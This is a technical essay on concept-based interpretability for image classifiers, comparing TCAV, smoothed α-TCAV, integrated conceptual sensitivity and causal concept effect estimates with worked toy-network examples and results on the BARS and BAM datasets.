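To judge accuracy, they compared the scores with the signs given by a reference CAV from a separate, larger set of images. They built two such references. The pooled reference subtracts the average of all birds without an attribute from the average of all birds with it. Some attributes are common in some species and rare in others, so this direction may partly represent species. The balanced reference makes the comparison within each species and then averages the results. $\alpha^\dagger$ did best against the pooled reference, while $\alpha^*$ generally did better against the balanced one.

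For some of the smoothed scores, the error against the balanced reference even rose slightly as the probe set grew. Schnoor and colleagues explain that the CAV was converging on a different direction from the balanced one, and that less noise makes the difference easier to see. Smoothing can't correct an error in the CAV's direction.

The experiment supports the claims about variance, but both references are themselves CAVs, so agreement with them doesn't show that changing the attribute in a photograph would change the prediction, as Schnoor and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, with a rank correlation close to one between $\alpha^*$-TCAV and Multi-TCAV, and between $\alpha^\dagger$-TCAV and the original score. If the original method ranks an ignored concept near the top because the concept's sensitivity is small but always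 positive, $\alpha^\dagger$-TCAV will probably rank it there too.

### Does smoothing correct a small, steady sensitivity?

Colour in the two-activation network is an example of that case. In the next table, the CAV is the difference between the average green bar and the average red bar, and the derivatives are those of the normal model's logit. The right score for colour is close to 0.5.

| Bars of each colour | Sign-based score is 1 in | Average with $\alpha^\dagger$ | Average with $\alpha^*$ ($s = 5$) | Average with $\alpha = 3$ |
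|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% of draws | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 84% of draws | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 50,000 | 99.9% of draws | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

With few images, both recommended values of $\alpha$ give a reasonable average score, but only because the CAV is too noisy to determine the sign of the sensitivity. As the probe set grows, both scores approach 1, although colour still has just as little influence on the output. Dividing by $\tau_i$ compares the sensitivity to colour with the uncertainty of the CAV, not with the sensitivity to orientation. If every gradient became a thousand times smaller, $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ would shrink by the same factor and the score wouldn't change.

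This result is mathematically correct, because $\alpha^\dagger$ is designed to give the probability that the influence is positive, and in this network the influence is positive. But someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on colour needs to know how large the influence is, and near certainty about its sign doesn't show that.

With a fixed $\alpha$, the score still reflects the size of $\mu$. Schnoor and colleagues show that with enough images the average score approaches $\Phi(\alpha\mu)$, which is near 0.5 when $\mu$ is small. The score settles there because the curve does not get steeper as the CAV improves. Keeping the batch size $n$ fixed and adding more batches has a similar effect, since $\alpha^*$ then approaches the constant $\sqrt{n}/\sigma$. In the example, batches of 50 bars of each colour would keep colour's score near 0.54 however many batches the analyst added.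 But the result depends on the batch size, and batches of 50,000 would again give colour a false score of 1.

The analyst then has to decide what counts as a small sensitivity, a decision that using only signs was meant to avoid. The value $\alpha = 3$ works here because the derivatives of the logit are 1 for orientation and 0.01 for colour. If the analyst differentiates the probability instead, the sensitivity to orientation is only 0.006 or 0.007, because the probability is already close to 0 or 1 for every bar and the sigmoid is nearly flat there. With $\alpha = 3$, orientation would score 0.51, although turning the bar changes the probability by 0.99. A derivative at a single point can be tiny for a concept that decides the output, so taking its size into account isn't enough to separate the concept a model uses from the one it ignores.

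## Does adding up gradients along the concept direction correct the error?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a network with one input, $x$, to show how a derivative at one point can mislead. The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

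Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a reference point $x'$ that stands for "no information", such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt .$$

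In the example, with 0 as the reference point, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points on the line are enough to estimate the integral to within 5%.

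### From pixels to concepts

Schrouff and colleagues apply the same idea to a CAV and call the result integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). Let $a$ be the image's activations at some layer, $a'$ the reference point in the same layer, $v_C$ the CAV and $h_k$ the probability of class $k$. An analyst then:

1. chooses the reference point $a'$;
2. follows the straight line from $a'$ to $a$;
3. averages the sensitivity to the concept along that line;
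4. multiplies the average by the distance the line covers in the direction of the CAV.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k(a, a') = \big((a - a') \cdot v_C\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \, dt .$$

The network with two activations shows what this changes. Its output is $\sigma(w \cdot a)$ with $w = (1, 0.01)$, and a vertical green bar has activations (5, 5). Take (0, 0) as the reference point, where the network is undecided:

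| Share of the way from (0, 0) to (5, 5) | Probability of "vertical" | Sensitivity to orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.779 | 0.172 |
| 1/2 | 0.926 | 0.069 |
| 3/4 | 0.978 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

The original method uses only the last row. The sensitivity to orientation averages 0.098 over the whole line. The line covers a distance of 5 in that direction, so the ICS of orientation is 0.489. The sensitivity to colour is a hundredth as large at every point, which gives colour an ICS of 0.005. The two scores add up to 0.494, the full rise in the probability.

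The ICS scores add up here only because the two CAVs are at right angles and there are no other activations. In general, ICS scores don't satisfy completeness, and they can exceed 1, though Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw this happen.

If the output doesn't respond to a concept anywhere on the line, the ICS is exactly 0. As long as the reference point doesn't depend on the CAV, reversing the CAV so that it points from green to red leaves the ICS unchanged, because the CAV appears in both factors. The sign of the ICS therefore shows whether this picture's colour, whichever it is, raised or lowered the output compared with the reference point.

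To score a whole class, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS over its images, so positive and negative scores can cancel. In the example, the colour score is 0.0049 for the vertical green bar and −0.0050 for the vertical red bar. If colour had ten times the weight, the scores would be 0.045 and −0.054, and the average would still be close to zero. An average near zero is therefore weaker evidence that a model ignores a concept than a score near zero on every image. Schrouff and colleagues do show individual scores for four images from their BARS orientation model. The colour scores are close to zero on all four, while the orientation scores are close to 0.5 on vertical bars and −0.5 on horizontal ones.

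### What counts as "no information"?

Schrouff and colleagues tried two groups of reference points. The first group is meant to be uninformative: a black image, a white image, random noise, the average or median of all images, and a point of maximum uncertainty, which is the nearest set of activations that leaves the model undecided. They tested what the BARS orientation model makes of several of these:

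| Reference point | Probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|
| Maximum uncertainty | 50% |
| Random noise | 60% on average, standard deviation 41 points |
| Black image | 62% |
| Average of the images' pixels | 66% |
| White image | 100% |
| Average of the images' activations | 1% to 6%, depending on the layer |

Several of these starting points are far from neutral. The model usually classifies noise with high confidence, sometimes as "vertical" and sometimes as "horizontal". It assigns a white image a 100% probability of showing a vertical bar. An image with a real vertical bar also gets 100%, so its integrated gradients measured from white must add up to about zero, even though orientation determines the model's answer.

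In the second group, the reference point is the image with the concept removed. Schrouff and colleagues subtract a multiple of the CAV from the activations, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the removal. A natural choice of $\lambda$ moves the activations exactly to the boundary of the concept classifier, where its output favors neither the presence nor the absence of the concept.

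For two of these reference points, they derive formulas that replace the integral.

### Maximum uncertainty: a squared cosine

Suppose the layer feeds directly into a single sigmoid output, $h(a) = \sigma(w \cdot a)$, leaving out the constant term for simplicity. The nearest undecided point lies straight down the weight vector:

$$a' = a - (w \cdot a)\frac{w}{\|w\|^2} .$$

On the line from $a'$ to $a$, the logit rises evenly from 0 to $w \cdot a$. The average slope of the sigmoid is therefore the total rise divided by the distance, $(\sigma(w \cdot a) - 0.5)/(w \cdot a)$, and the average sensitivity is that number times $w \cdot v_C$. The distance covered along the CAV is $(w \cdot a)(w \cdot v_C)/\|w\|^2$. Multiplying the two gives

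$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = \left(\frac{w \cdot v_C}{\|w\|}\right)^2 \big(\sigma(w \cdot a) - 0.5\big) .$$

Since the CAV has length one, the first factor is the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights. In the example, this factor is 0.0001 for colour and 0.9999 for orientation. The vertical green bar has a probability of 0.9936, so the ICS is 0.4936 for orientation and 0.00005 for colour. The sign-based score is 1 for both concepts.

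Squaring the cosine also prevents the accidental flips, because changing the small weight from 0.01 to −0.01 leaves the squared cosine unchanged. A CAV that leans 4.6 degrees towards "vertical" gives colour a score of 0.0040, and one that leans as far towards "horizontal" gives it 0.0024. The same two CAVs move the sign-based score from 1 to 0. Adding probe images brings the false score back with the recommended versions of α-TCAV, but not with this score, because it keeps the size of the sensitivity and doesn't divide it by the CAV's uncertainty.

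However, the formula can give colour a score close to zero even when its effect is large, because its weight is small. In the variant that stores green as 500 and red as −500, repainting a bar matters as much as turning it, but the squared cosine is still 0.0001 and colour still scores 0.00005. The nearest undecided point differs from the picture almost only in orientation, because that is the shorter way to the boundary, so colour hardly changes along the line between them. When the scores are measured from (0, 0) instead, colour and orientation correctly score 0.25 each.

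### Concept removed: the difference between two predictions

When the reference point is $a' = a - \lambda v_C$, the line runs along the CAV and nowhere else. With a CAV of length one, the distance is $\lambda$ and

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k = \lambda \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t\lambda v_C\big) \cdot v_C \, dt = h_k(a) - h_k(a') .$$

The integral of a derivative is the change in the function, so the score is the model's prediction for the picture minus its prediction after the concept is removed. This holds at any layer and for any number of classes, and computing the score takes two passes through the last part of the network. With other reference points, Schrouff and colleagues computed about 50 gradients per picture, which can require too much memory in layers with hundreds of thousands of activations.

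The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small strength hardly changes the prediction, so every concept scores low, and that a very large one can change it so much that every direction looks relevant. They leave tuning it to later work. The vertical green bar shows both ends:

| Removal strength $\lambda$ | ICS of orientation | ICS of colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.000006 |
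| 5 | 0.481 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

A strength of 10 turns the activations of a green bar into those of a red one, so the colour score of 0.0007 is exactly the effect of repainting. A strength of 1,000 moves the activations a hundred times as far as any real repainting and makes colour look as important as orientation. If the small weight were −0.01, colour would score −0.007 at the same strength. With a large enough $\lambda$, ICS is again close to the sign-based score and jumps in the same way.

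Even a moderate removal isn't the same as editing the picture. Schrouff and colleagues note that there may be no image with the activations $a'$. In their experiments they could sometimes find one, but it looked identical to the original. The concept classifier's output had flipped, while the model's prediction hadn't changed. A CAV can therefore describe a change in the activations that is unrelated to what people see, so Schrouff and colleagues don't present ICS as an estimate of the causal concept effect that Goyal and colleagues measure.

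### Results on the bars

The next table gives the median model contrast score (MCS) of ICS on BARS, with 95% intervals from resampling the probe images. For ICS, a larger MCS is better.

| Concept and layer | From a black image | From maximum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, layer 1 | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.47 (0.45 to 0.47) |
| Colour, layer 2 | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) | 0.36 (0.33 to 0.37) |
| Colour, layer 3 | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) | 0.34 (0.33 to 0.34) |
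| Orientation, layer 1 | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 0.46 (0.43 to 0.47) |
| Orientation, layer 2 | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) | 0.47 (0.45 to 0.48) |
| Orientation, layer 3 | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) | 0.35 (0.34 to 0.36) |

No interval is close to zero. The clearest gain is for colour at layer 2, where the sign-based score almost never distinguished the model that depends on colour from the one that doesn't. ICS distinguishes them in almost every resample, with either reference point.

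The sizes of these leads also make sense. The model already gives a black image 62% for "vertical", so a vertical bar can add only 38 points, which is close to orientation's lead of 0.33 to 0.42. Starting from maximum uncertainty, a bar can add 50 points, and orientation leads by 0.46 and 0.47 at the first two layers. The lead is only 0.35 at the third layer, probably because it is scaled by the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the model's own weight vector. If the ignored concept scores about zero, the squared cosine is 0.7 and the angle is about 33 degrees, even though the CAV separates horizontal bars from vertical ones perfectly.

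### Results on photographs

BAM is less favourable. This table gives the range of the six median scores, for three objects and three scenes, at four depths of the ResNet50 models:

| Layer | Concept removed, $\lambda = 100$ | Black image | Maximum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv3 | −0.03 to 0.25 | not reported | not reported |
| conv4 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |
| conv5 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
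| Last | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

With the concept removed, summing the gradients works well at the last layer. The three scenes score 0.83 to 0.92 and the three objects 0.73 to 0.75, and no interval is wider than 0.11. The sign-based intervals at the same layer mostly run from 0 to 1.

The advantage disappears in the shallower layers. At conv3, five of the six intervals include zero. This is expected for objects, which neither model encodes at that layer. Both models do encode scenes there, but the scene medians are only 0.10 to 0.25. At conv4 the scene medians rise to 0.31 to 0.53, with intervals entirely above zero, about the same as the sign-based score at that layer.

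The other two columns are harder to judge. At the last layer every interval lies above zero, so even from maximum uncertainty ICS reliably ranks a concept higher in the model that needs it than in the model that ignores it. But an analyst normally has only one model and can't make this comparison. At maximum uncertainty each of ten classes has a probability of 0.1, so a confidently recognised dog raises the probability of its class by about 0.9, yet the concept "dog" scores only 0.05 higher in the model that needs it. Someone who saw a score of that size for a single model could easily conclude that the model pays little attention to dogs.

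Schrouff and colleagues suggest two causes for the small scores: layers with very many activations, and a poor match between the integrated gradients and the CAV, which varies with the reference point. The first can't apply to the last layer, which has only ten activations, the logits. The second fits better. If the reference point is a black image, the line from its activations to the picture's can run in any direction, and only the part along the CAV counts toward the score. If the reference point is the picture's activations with the concept removed, the whole line runs along the CAV, so all of it counts.

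### Was a strength of 100 too strong?

Schrouff and colleagues warn that a setting like $\lambda = 100$, which gave the best BAM results, can make every direction look relevant. Judging by the scores, that probably didn't happen here. When the concept is removed, ICS is the difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. "Bamboo forest" leads by 0.92, so it scored at most 0.08 in the object model. If the removal had been too strong, it would have scored high in both models and its MCS would have been near zero.

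The meaning of the strength is still unclear. Moving ten logits by 100 units in almost any direction would reduce the probability of at least one class to almost zero, and the MCS formula takes the highest score over all classes. The real steps must have been much shorter, unless the calculation differed from the formula. One possible explanation is that Schrouff and colleagues don't assume a CAV of length one for this kind of reference point. A strength of 100 would then mean a step of 100 times the length of the classifier's weight vector, which could be small.

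If so, the length of the step would differ between CAVs. Their classifiers use a penalty that shrinks the weights, and a classifier that can barely recognise a concept tends to end up with very small ones. "Dog" might then score low in the scene model partly because its CAV was short, whether or not a longer step would have affected the model. This is less of a concern for scenes, which the object model does encode and which have the best scores in the table.

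Comparing the two BAM models shows that the chosen $\lambda$ worked, but an ordinary classifier offers no such check, and a value that suits one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another. Choosing $\lambda$ so that the concept classifier becomes undecided at least adapts the step to each image. Schrouff and colleagues used that version on BARS, but their BAM tables don't include it.

### Too few images for too many activations

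ICS depends on an accurate CAV more than the sign-based score seems to. With the squared-cosine formula, a CAV that is 60 degrees off reduces a relevant concept's score by three quarters, whereas the sign-based score would still be 1. In a wide layer, a badly estimated CAV can be almost at right angles to the weights, and squaring such a small cosine gives every concept a score near zero, with no indication that the CAV is at fault. When Schrouff and colleagues first applied the method to large models with few probe images, they got values below 0.1%.

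They tested this explanation on BARS by training CAVs with fewer images per activation. When the ratio fell from 30 images per activation to 0.1, the MCS fell from 45% to 15%. If the squared-cosine formula applies, with its ceiling of 50%, the angle between the CAV and the weight vector grew from about 18 degrees to about 57. Even a ratio of 0.1 is high for photograph classifiers. A layer with 400,000 activations would need 40,000 probe images to reach it, and analysts usually have a few hundred at most.

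Collecting more images is expensive, so they used the altered copies they had added to the BAM probe sets. This raised the MCS at most layers with the concept-removing reference point, but the gains were larger in the deep layers than in the shallow ones, where improvement was most needed. With a black image as the reference point, it helped only slightly. Other penalties on the classifier's weights didn't raise the scores.

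Computing the CAV differently might correct more of the error. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that CAVs from support vector machines can be noisy enough to produce arbitrary TCAV scores. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), which also combines CAVs with integrated gradients, computes them by subtracting average activations instead, partly because earlier work had found that this gives more consistent CAVs. I don't know of a test of ICS on BAM with CAVs of that kind, but running one would take little compute.

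### Is it the adding up that helps?

Unlike the sign-based score, ICS keeps the size of the sensitivity and adds up sensitivities along a line instead of taking one at the end. Schrouff and colleagues compare it only with the sign-based score, so their tables don't show which of the two changes accounts for the difference in results. A plain average of the ordinary sensitivities would have been the natural third score to compare, and Captum's *TCAV NLP* tutorial already describes such a score, based on magnitudes instead of signs. In the BARS orientation model, the ordinary sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, so the plain average might have separated the two concepts as well. The plain average does separate the concepts in the two-activation network, where the sensitivities differ by a factor of 100 both at the picture itself and along the line.

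Integration does give the numbers a usable scale. An ICS of 0.49 for orientation can be read as 49 percentage points of probability, while an ordinary sensitivity of 0.006 means little by itself. Integration also protects against a concept looking weak only because the model is already certain.

Adding up gradients would not have helped if the score ignored the size of the total. Captum's *TCAV Image* tutorial uses integrated gradients without multiplying by distance. For the vertical green bar, with the same path as before, this gives 0.098 for orientation and 0.001 for colour. Both are positive, so a score that counts signs would still be 1 for both.

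De Santis and colleagues also make both changes together. They compute integrated gradients for a layer's activations, starting from zero, and weight them by the CAV. To test the method, they added coloured squares with letters to pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, varying the share of training pictures with letters from none to all. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures with the wrong letter. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and letters in every network trained with letters, although the accuracy varied widely. The scores from their own method mostly followed the accuracy. They attribute the difference to the size of the gradients, which is plausible, but they again did not compare their method with a plain average.

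Later methods have mostly kept zero as the reference point and changed what varies along the line. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) and *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describe an image's activations as a weighted mixture of concepts and raise the weights from zero to their actual values. *Decompose the model* (2024) also traces how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, the output is the gap between two classes' logits. Because the line runs through the concept weights, the scores add up to the change in that gap for the reconstructed activations. ICS has no such guarantee for hand-picked concepts, so an analyst can't tell from low scores whether the model relies on something they didn't test.

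## What happens when the irrelevant concept is made to correlate with the label?

Colour doesn't help a classifier when the labels are balanced across colours, but ordinary photographs are rarely balanced. Cars often appear next to bicycles, for example, and a network that learns to recognise bicycles may or may not rely on the cars. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues argued that even a correlation of 0.8 between the two doesn't show whether the network relies on the cars. If the training pictures are varied enough, the network can learn to recognise the bicycle itself, and its output will hardly change when someone edits the cars out. They made the BARS images to test whether explanation methods can distinguish networks that rely on the correlated feature from networks that don't.

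### Changing a concept and selecting for it

Their yardstick is the causal concept effect (CaCE). For a concept $C$, a classifier output $f$ and images $I$, it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)] .$$

The do-operator comes from the theory of causal inference and stands for an intervention. For $do(C=1)$ someone takes every picture and makes its bar red, leaving everything else alone. That differs from picking out the pictures whose bars are already red, which gives the plain difference in average output:

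$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C=0] .$$

If 60% of 500 horizontal bars and 40% of 500 vertical bars are red, and the rest are green, a network that ignores colour and makes no mistakes will classify 300 of the 500 red bars and 200 of the 500 green bars as horizontal. The plain difference between these proportions is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but CaCE is zero because repainting a bar never changes its classification.

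An analyst can compute CaCE exactly on BARS by repainting the bars, subtracting the network's output for green bars from its output for red bars, and averaging the differences. The average can cover any set of pictures, such as only those the network gets wrong.

### Biased bars and biased scenes

Goyal and colleagues drew several sets of bars with different shares of red in each class and trained a small classifier on each set to identify the bars' orientation. They did the same with photographs built like those in BAM, pasting one cut-out object, always at the same size and in the same place, into chosen shares of the bathroom and shower scenes. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to tell the two kinds of scene apart. In the photographs, comparing the same scene with and without the object gives the exact effect.

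They chose bathrooms and showers because networks confused these scenes most. When two scene types were picked at random, the network could usually recognise the scenes without help, so it ignored the object and the effect was always zero.

The table gives results for the classes "horizontal" and "bathroom". The scene figures come from the revised version of the paper.

| Images | Share with the concept, by class | Exact effect (CaCE) | Plain difference | TCAV |
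|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.699 | 0.968 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.490 | 0.944 |

Orientation determines the label perfectly in all four sets of bars, yet colour has no effect in one network and a large effect in another. In the 99/1 set, a network that used colour alone would be right on 99% of its training pictures, so learning orientation, which is harder to work out than colour, would improve its accuracy only slightly.

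The plain difference mostly reflects the pictures rather than the classifier's use of colour. For the four sets of bars, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would score 0.20, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.64, close to the values in the table. At 99/1, a classifier that used only colour would score 1.00, so the plain difference is nearly the same whether a classifier relies on colour completely or not at all.

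CaCE can also hide differences between the classes because it averages over both. In the 99/50 set, both colours are common among vertical bars, but green horizontal bars are rare. If colour had no effect on the vertical bars, the average effect of 0.395 would mean an effect of 0.79 on the horizontal bars.

### When nobody can edit the pictures

Few photographs come with a program that can redraw them. The textbook alternative is to compare pictures that differ in the concept but agree in everything else that matters, and then average over those comparisons:

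$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0=c_0)] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0=c_0,\, C=c]\; p(c) .$$

Here $C$ stands for all the other concepts. On the 60/40 bars, this means comparing red with green among the horizontal bars, doing the same among the vertical ones, and averaging the two differences. For a network that ignores colour, both differences are zero, so the false 0.2 disappears. The formula is correct only if $C$ includes every concept that influences the picture and is correlated with $C_0$, and nobody can guarantee that for photographs. The formula also needs enough images that break the correlation, and at 99/1 only 5 of 500 horizontal bars are green.

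Goyal and colleagues approximate the missing pictures with a conditional variational autoencoder. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses a picture into a short code. The other half, the decoder, draws a picture from a code, a class label and a concept label. After training it on labelled pictures, they estimate CaCE in two ways:

- Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It draws two pictures from the same random code and class label, one with the concept and one without, and averages the difference in the classifier's output over many codes.
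- EncDec-CaCE starts from a real picture. It encodes the picture, decodes it with the opposite concept label, and compares the classifier's output for the result with its output for the original.

EncDec-CaCE can explain a single picture or a chosen group, which Dec-CaCE cannot, but it was much less accurate:

| Images | Shares | Exact effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.304 |
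| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.041 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |

On the 60/40 bars, neither estimate exceeded 0.021. Dec-CaCE is never off by more than 0.061, which is impressive at 99/1, where the autoencoder had to generate green horizontal bars with hardly any in its training data. EncDec-CaCE misses about half of the effect in four of the seven rows and nearly all of it in one. It compares a real image with a generated one, so its estimate reflects flaws in the generated image as well as the concept. Its results also varied between versions of the paper. In the original version, its estimate for the 99/1 scenes was 0.566, and the exact effect was 0.611.

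Without an exact effect to compare with, an analyst needs some other warning that the autoencoder has failed. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. One treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a strong effect on any accurate classifier. The other adds a meaningless mark to a random half of the pictures, which should have no effect. They ran both on coloured handwritten digits. The label's effect was 0.152, where they expected a value close to an upper limit of 0.2, and the mark's effect was 0.003. (The limit presumably arises because turning one digit into another can lower one of ten outputs by 1 and raise another by 1.)

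The paper says that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right. The checks also don't cover the hard case, where the concept correlates with the label, because the random mark is independent of the label. An autoencoder that learned to draw every green bar vertical could pass both checks and still give a badly wrong estimate of colour's effect.

### Does TCAV overstate the effect?

Goyal and colleagues conclude from their tables that TCAV exaggerates the importance of correlated concepts. Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because CaCE is a change in probability and the sign-based TCAV score is a share of pictures. At 99/1 on the bars, they take TCAV's score of 1.000 to mean that colour fully explains the decision, and object that the true effect is only 0.585. But the score means only that a small step towards red raises the output on every horizontal bar, which may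 well be true if red adds 0.585 on average. The same applies to every row in the tables with a sizeable effect.

That leaves the 60/40 bars, where the effect is zero. TCAV's neutral value is 0.5, so its score of 0.766 is too high by 0.266. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) rescales TCAV scores to start at zero, using |score − 0.5| / 0.5. On that scale, the 60/40 bars score 0.53 and the 60/40 scenes score 0.45. The error on the bars is therefore smaller than the table suggests, but still large.

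Comparing the order of the scores avoids the problem of scale. Within the table, TCAV ranks the networks almost perfectly by the size of the exact effect. But the networks with the largest effects also had the strongest correlations in their training pictures, so its scores could reflect either. The two differ in one further network, which Goyal and colleagues trained on bars of which 90% of the horizontal and 10% of the vertical ones were red, a correlation of 0.8. With enough training data, this network learned to ignore colour, and CaCE was 0. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0, ranking this network above two that scored 0.968 and 0.967, whose outputs shift by 0.395 and 0.476 when the bar changes colour.

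The 90/10 network also shows the risk in a common way of checking TCAV on photographs, which is to treat known correlations in the data as an approximate ground truth. A network can ignore a strong correlation. *E-TCAV* (2026), for example, uses correlations in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. A network that predicts hair colour may learn neckties as a shortcut, so "necktie" should score low for the class "blonde". Nobody knows whether a low score would be right until someone edits the neckties out of the photographs.

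*CEBaB* (2022) applies the exact comparison to text. Its paired texts differ in one concept, so we can compare the actual change in a model's output with the change an explanation method predicts. Most of the methods tested, which included TCAV and the plain difference, could not beat a simple baseline.

### Why a slight bias can fix the sign

The network with two activations shows how CaCE can be 0 while TCAV is 1. As before, $a_1$ is 5 for vertical and −5 for horizontal, and $a_2$ is 5 for green and −5 for red. Suppose that 90% of the vertical bars are green and 90% of the horizontal ones red. (This calculation is not from Goyal and colleagues.) With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the usual training loss is

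$$0.9 \log\big(1+e^{-5(w_1+w_2)}\big) + 0.1 \log\big(1+e^{-5(w_1-w_2)}\big),$$

where the last term covers the exceptions. As training goes on, $w_1$ keeps growing, because more confidence always lowers the loss. The colour weight stops where the pull of the typical bars equals that of the exceptions. For a confident network this happens when

$$0.9\, e^{-5w_2} = 0.1\, e^{5w_2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_2 = \frac{\ln 9}{10} \approx 0.22 .$$

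When $w_1$ reaches 2, repainting a bar changes the logit by 2.2 and turning it changes the logit by 20. Repainting changes the probability by 0.0001, so the CaCE rounds to 0.000. But the sensitivity to colour is 0.22 on every picture, so TCAV gives colour a score of 1.

If a share $p$ of the bars follow the pattern, the colour weight converges to $\ln(p/(1-p))/10$. When $p = 1/2$, this weight is zero, and the sign of the TCAV score depends on chance in training and sampling. When $p$ differs from $1/2$, the weight has a definite sign. The correlation therefore makes the score stable, and it passes every significance test.

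### What could "zero" mean on balanced bars?

Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV agreed with CaCE on the balanced bars and gave colour no importance. Schrouff and colleagues found colour significant at two of three layers in their own network, and they cite the earlier study as having observed a similar phenomenon. The earlier results fit that description only for the biased bars.

A raw score of 0 isn't neutral, so the "zero" may have come from a chart. In TCAV's released code, `plot_results()` draws a bar of height 0.01 with an asterisk for any concept that fails the significance test, whatever its average score. A concept that consistently scored 0.5 would therefore appear to have scored 0.

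This explanation would make the two studies largely compatible. A score that jumps between 0 and 1 will usually fail the test and appear as an asterisk, so the two groups could have described the same set of scores differently, one as zero importance and the other as instability. The explanation would not account for the layer where Schrouff and colleagues got the same false result in nearly every resample, so the networks or the chosen layers probably differed as well.

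### Correlation in the training set and in the probe set

TCAV learns its direction from a probe set, and colour can correlate with orientation in that set as well as in the training set. A correlation in the training set may change the network, while one in the probe set changes only the CAV. Goyal and colleagues report one TCAV score for each biased data set, so their tables don't show how much each correlation contributes to the score.

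The network with two activations can separate them. In a probe set with the same 90/10 pattern, the average green bar lies at (4, 5) and the average red bar at (−4, −5). Subtracting the red average from the green average gives a CAV along (8, 10), which is 39 degrees from pure colour. The table gives the derivative of the logit along this colour CAV, with $w_1 = 2$ throughout. For comparison, the derivative along the orientation CAV is 2.

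| Training set | Probe set | Sensitivity to colour | Sign-based score | Effect of repainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 0 | 0 or 1, by chance | 0 |
| Balanced | 90/10 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 90/10 | Balanced | 0.22 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The score is 1 in three of the four cases, but for different reasons. With a biased training set and a balanced probe set, the sensitivity is small, so a method that kept its magnitude could show that colour is unimportant. With a biased probe set, the sensitivity is more than half that of orientation, because the CAV is partly an orientation CAV, so keeping the magnitude doesn't help. Integrated conceptual sensitivity, measured from the point of maximum uncertainty, would attribute about 0.2 to colour, even though the network's output doesn't depend on colour.

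Rane and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions to vary the correlation in the training images and in the probe sets separately. They trained ten networks, inserting a microscope lens into between 0 and 90% of the melanoma pictures. They then tested the network trained without lenses on nine probe sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network stayed the same, so the importance of the lens should have stayed at zero. Instead, the score of a linear probe, which measures how well the lens can be read from the activations, rose with the correlation to 12% of the total over 18 concepts and classes. The CAV scores stayed high and fluctuated. With their own method, ICON, which divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts at once, the lens scored less than 1%.

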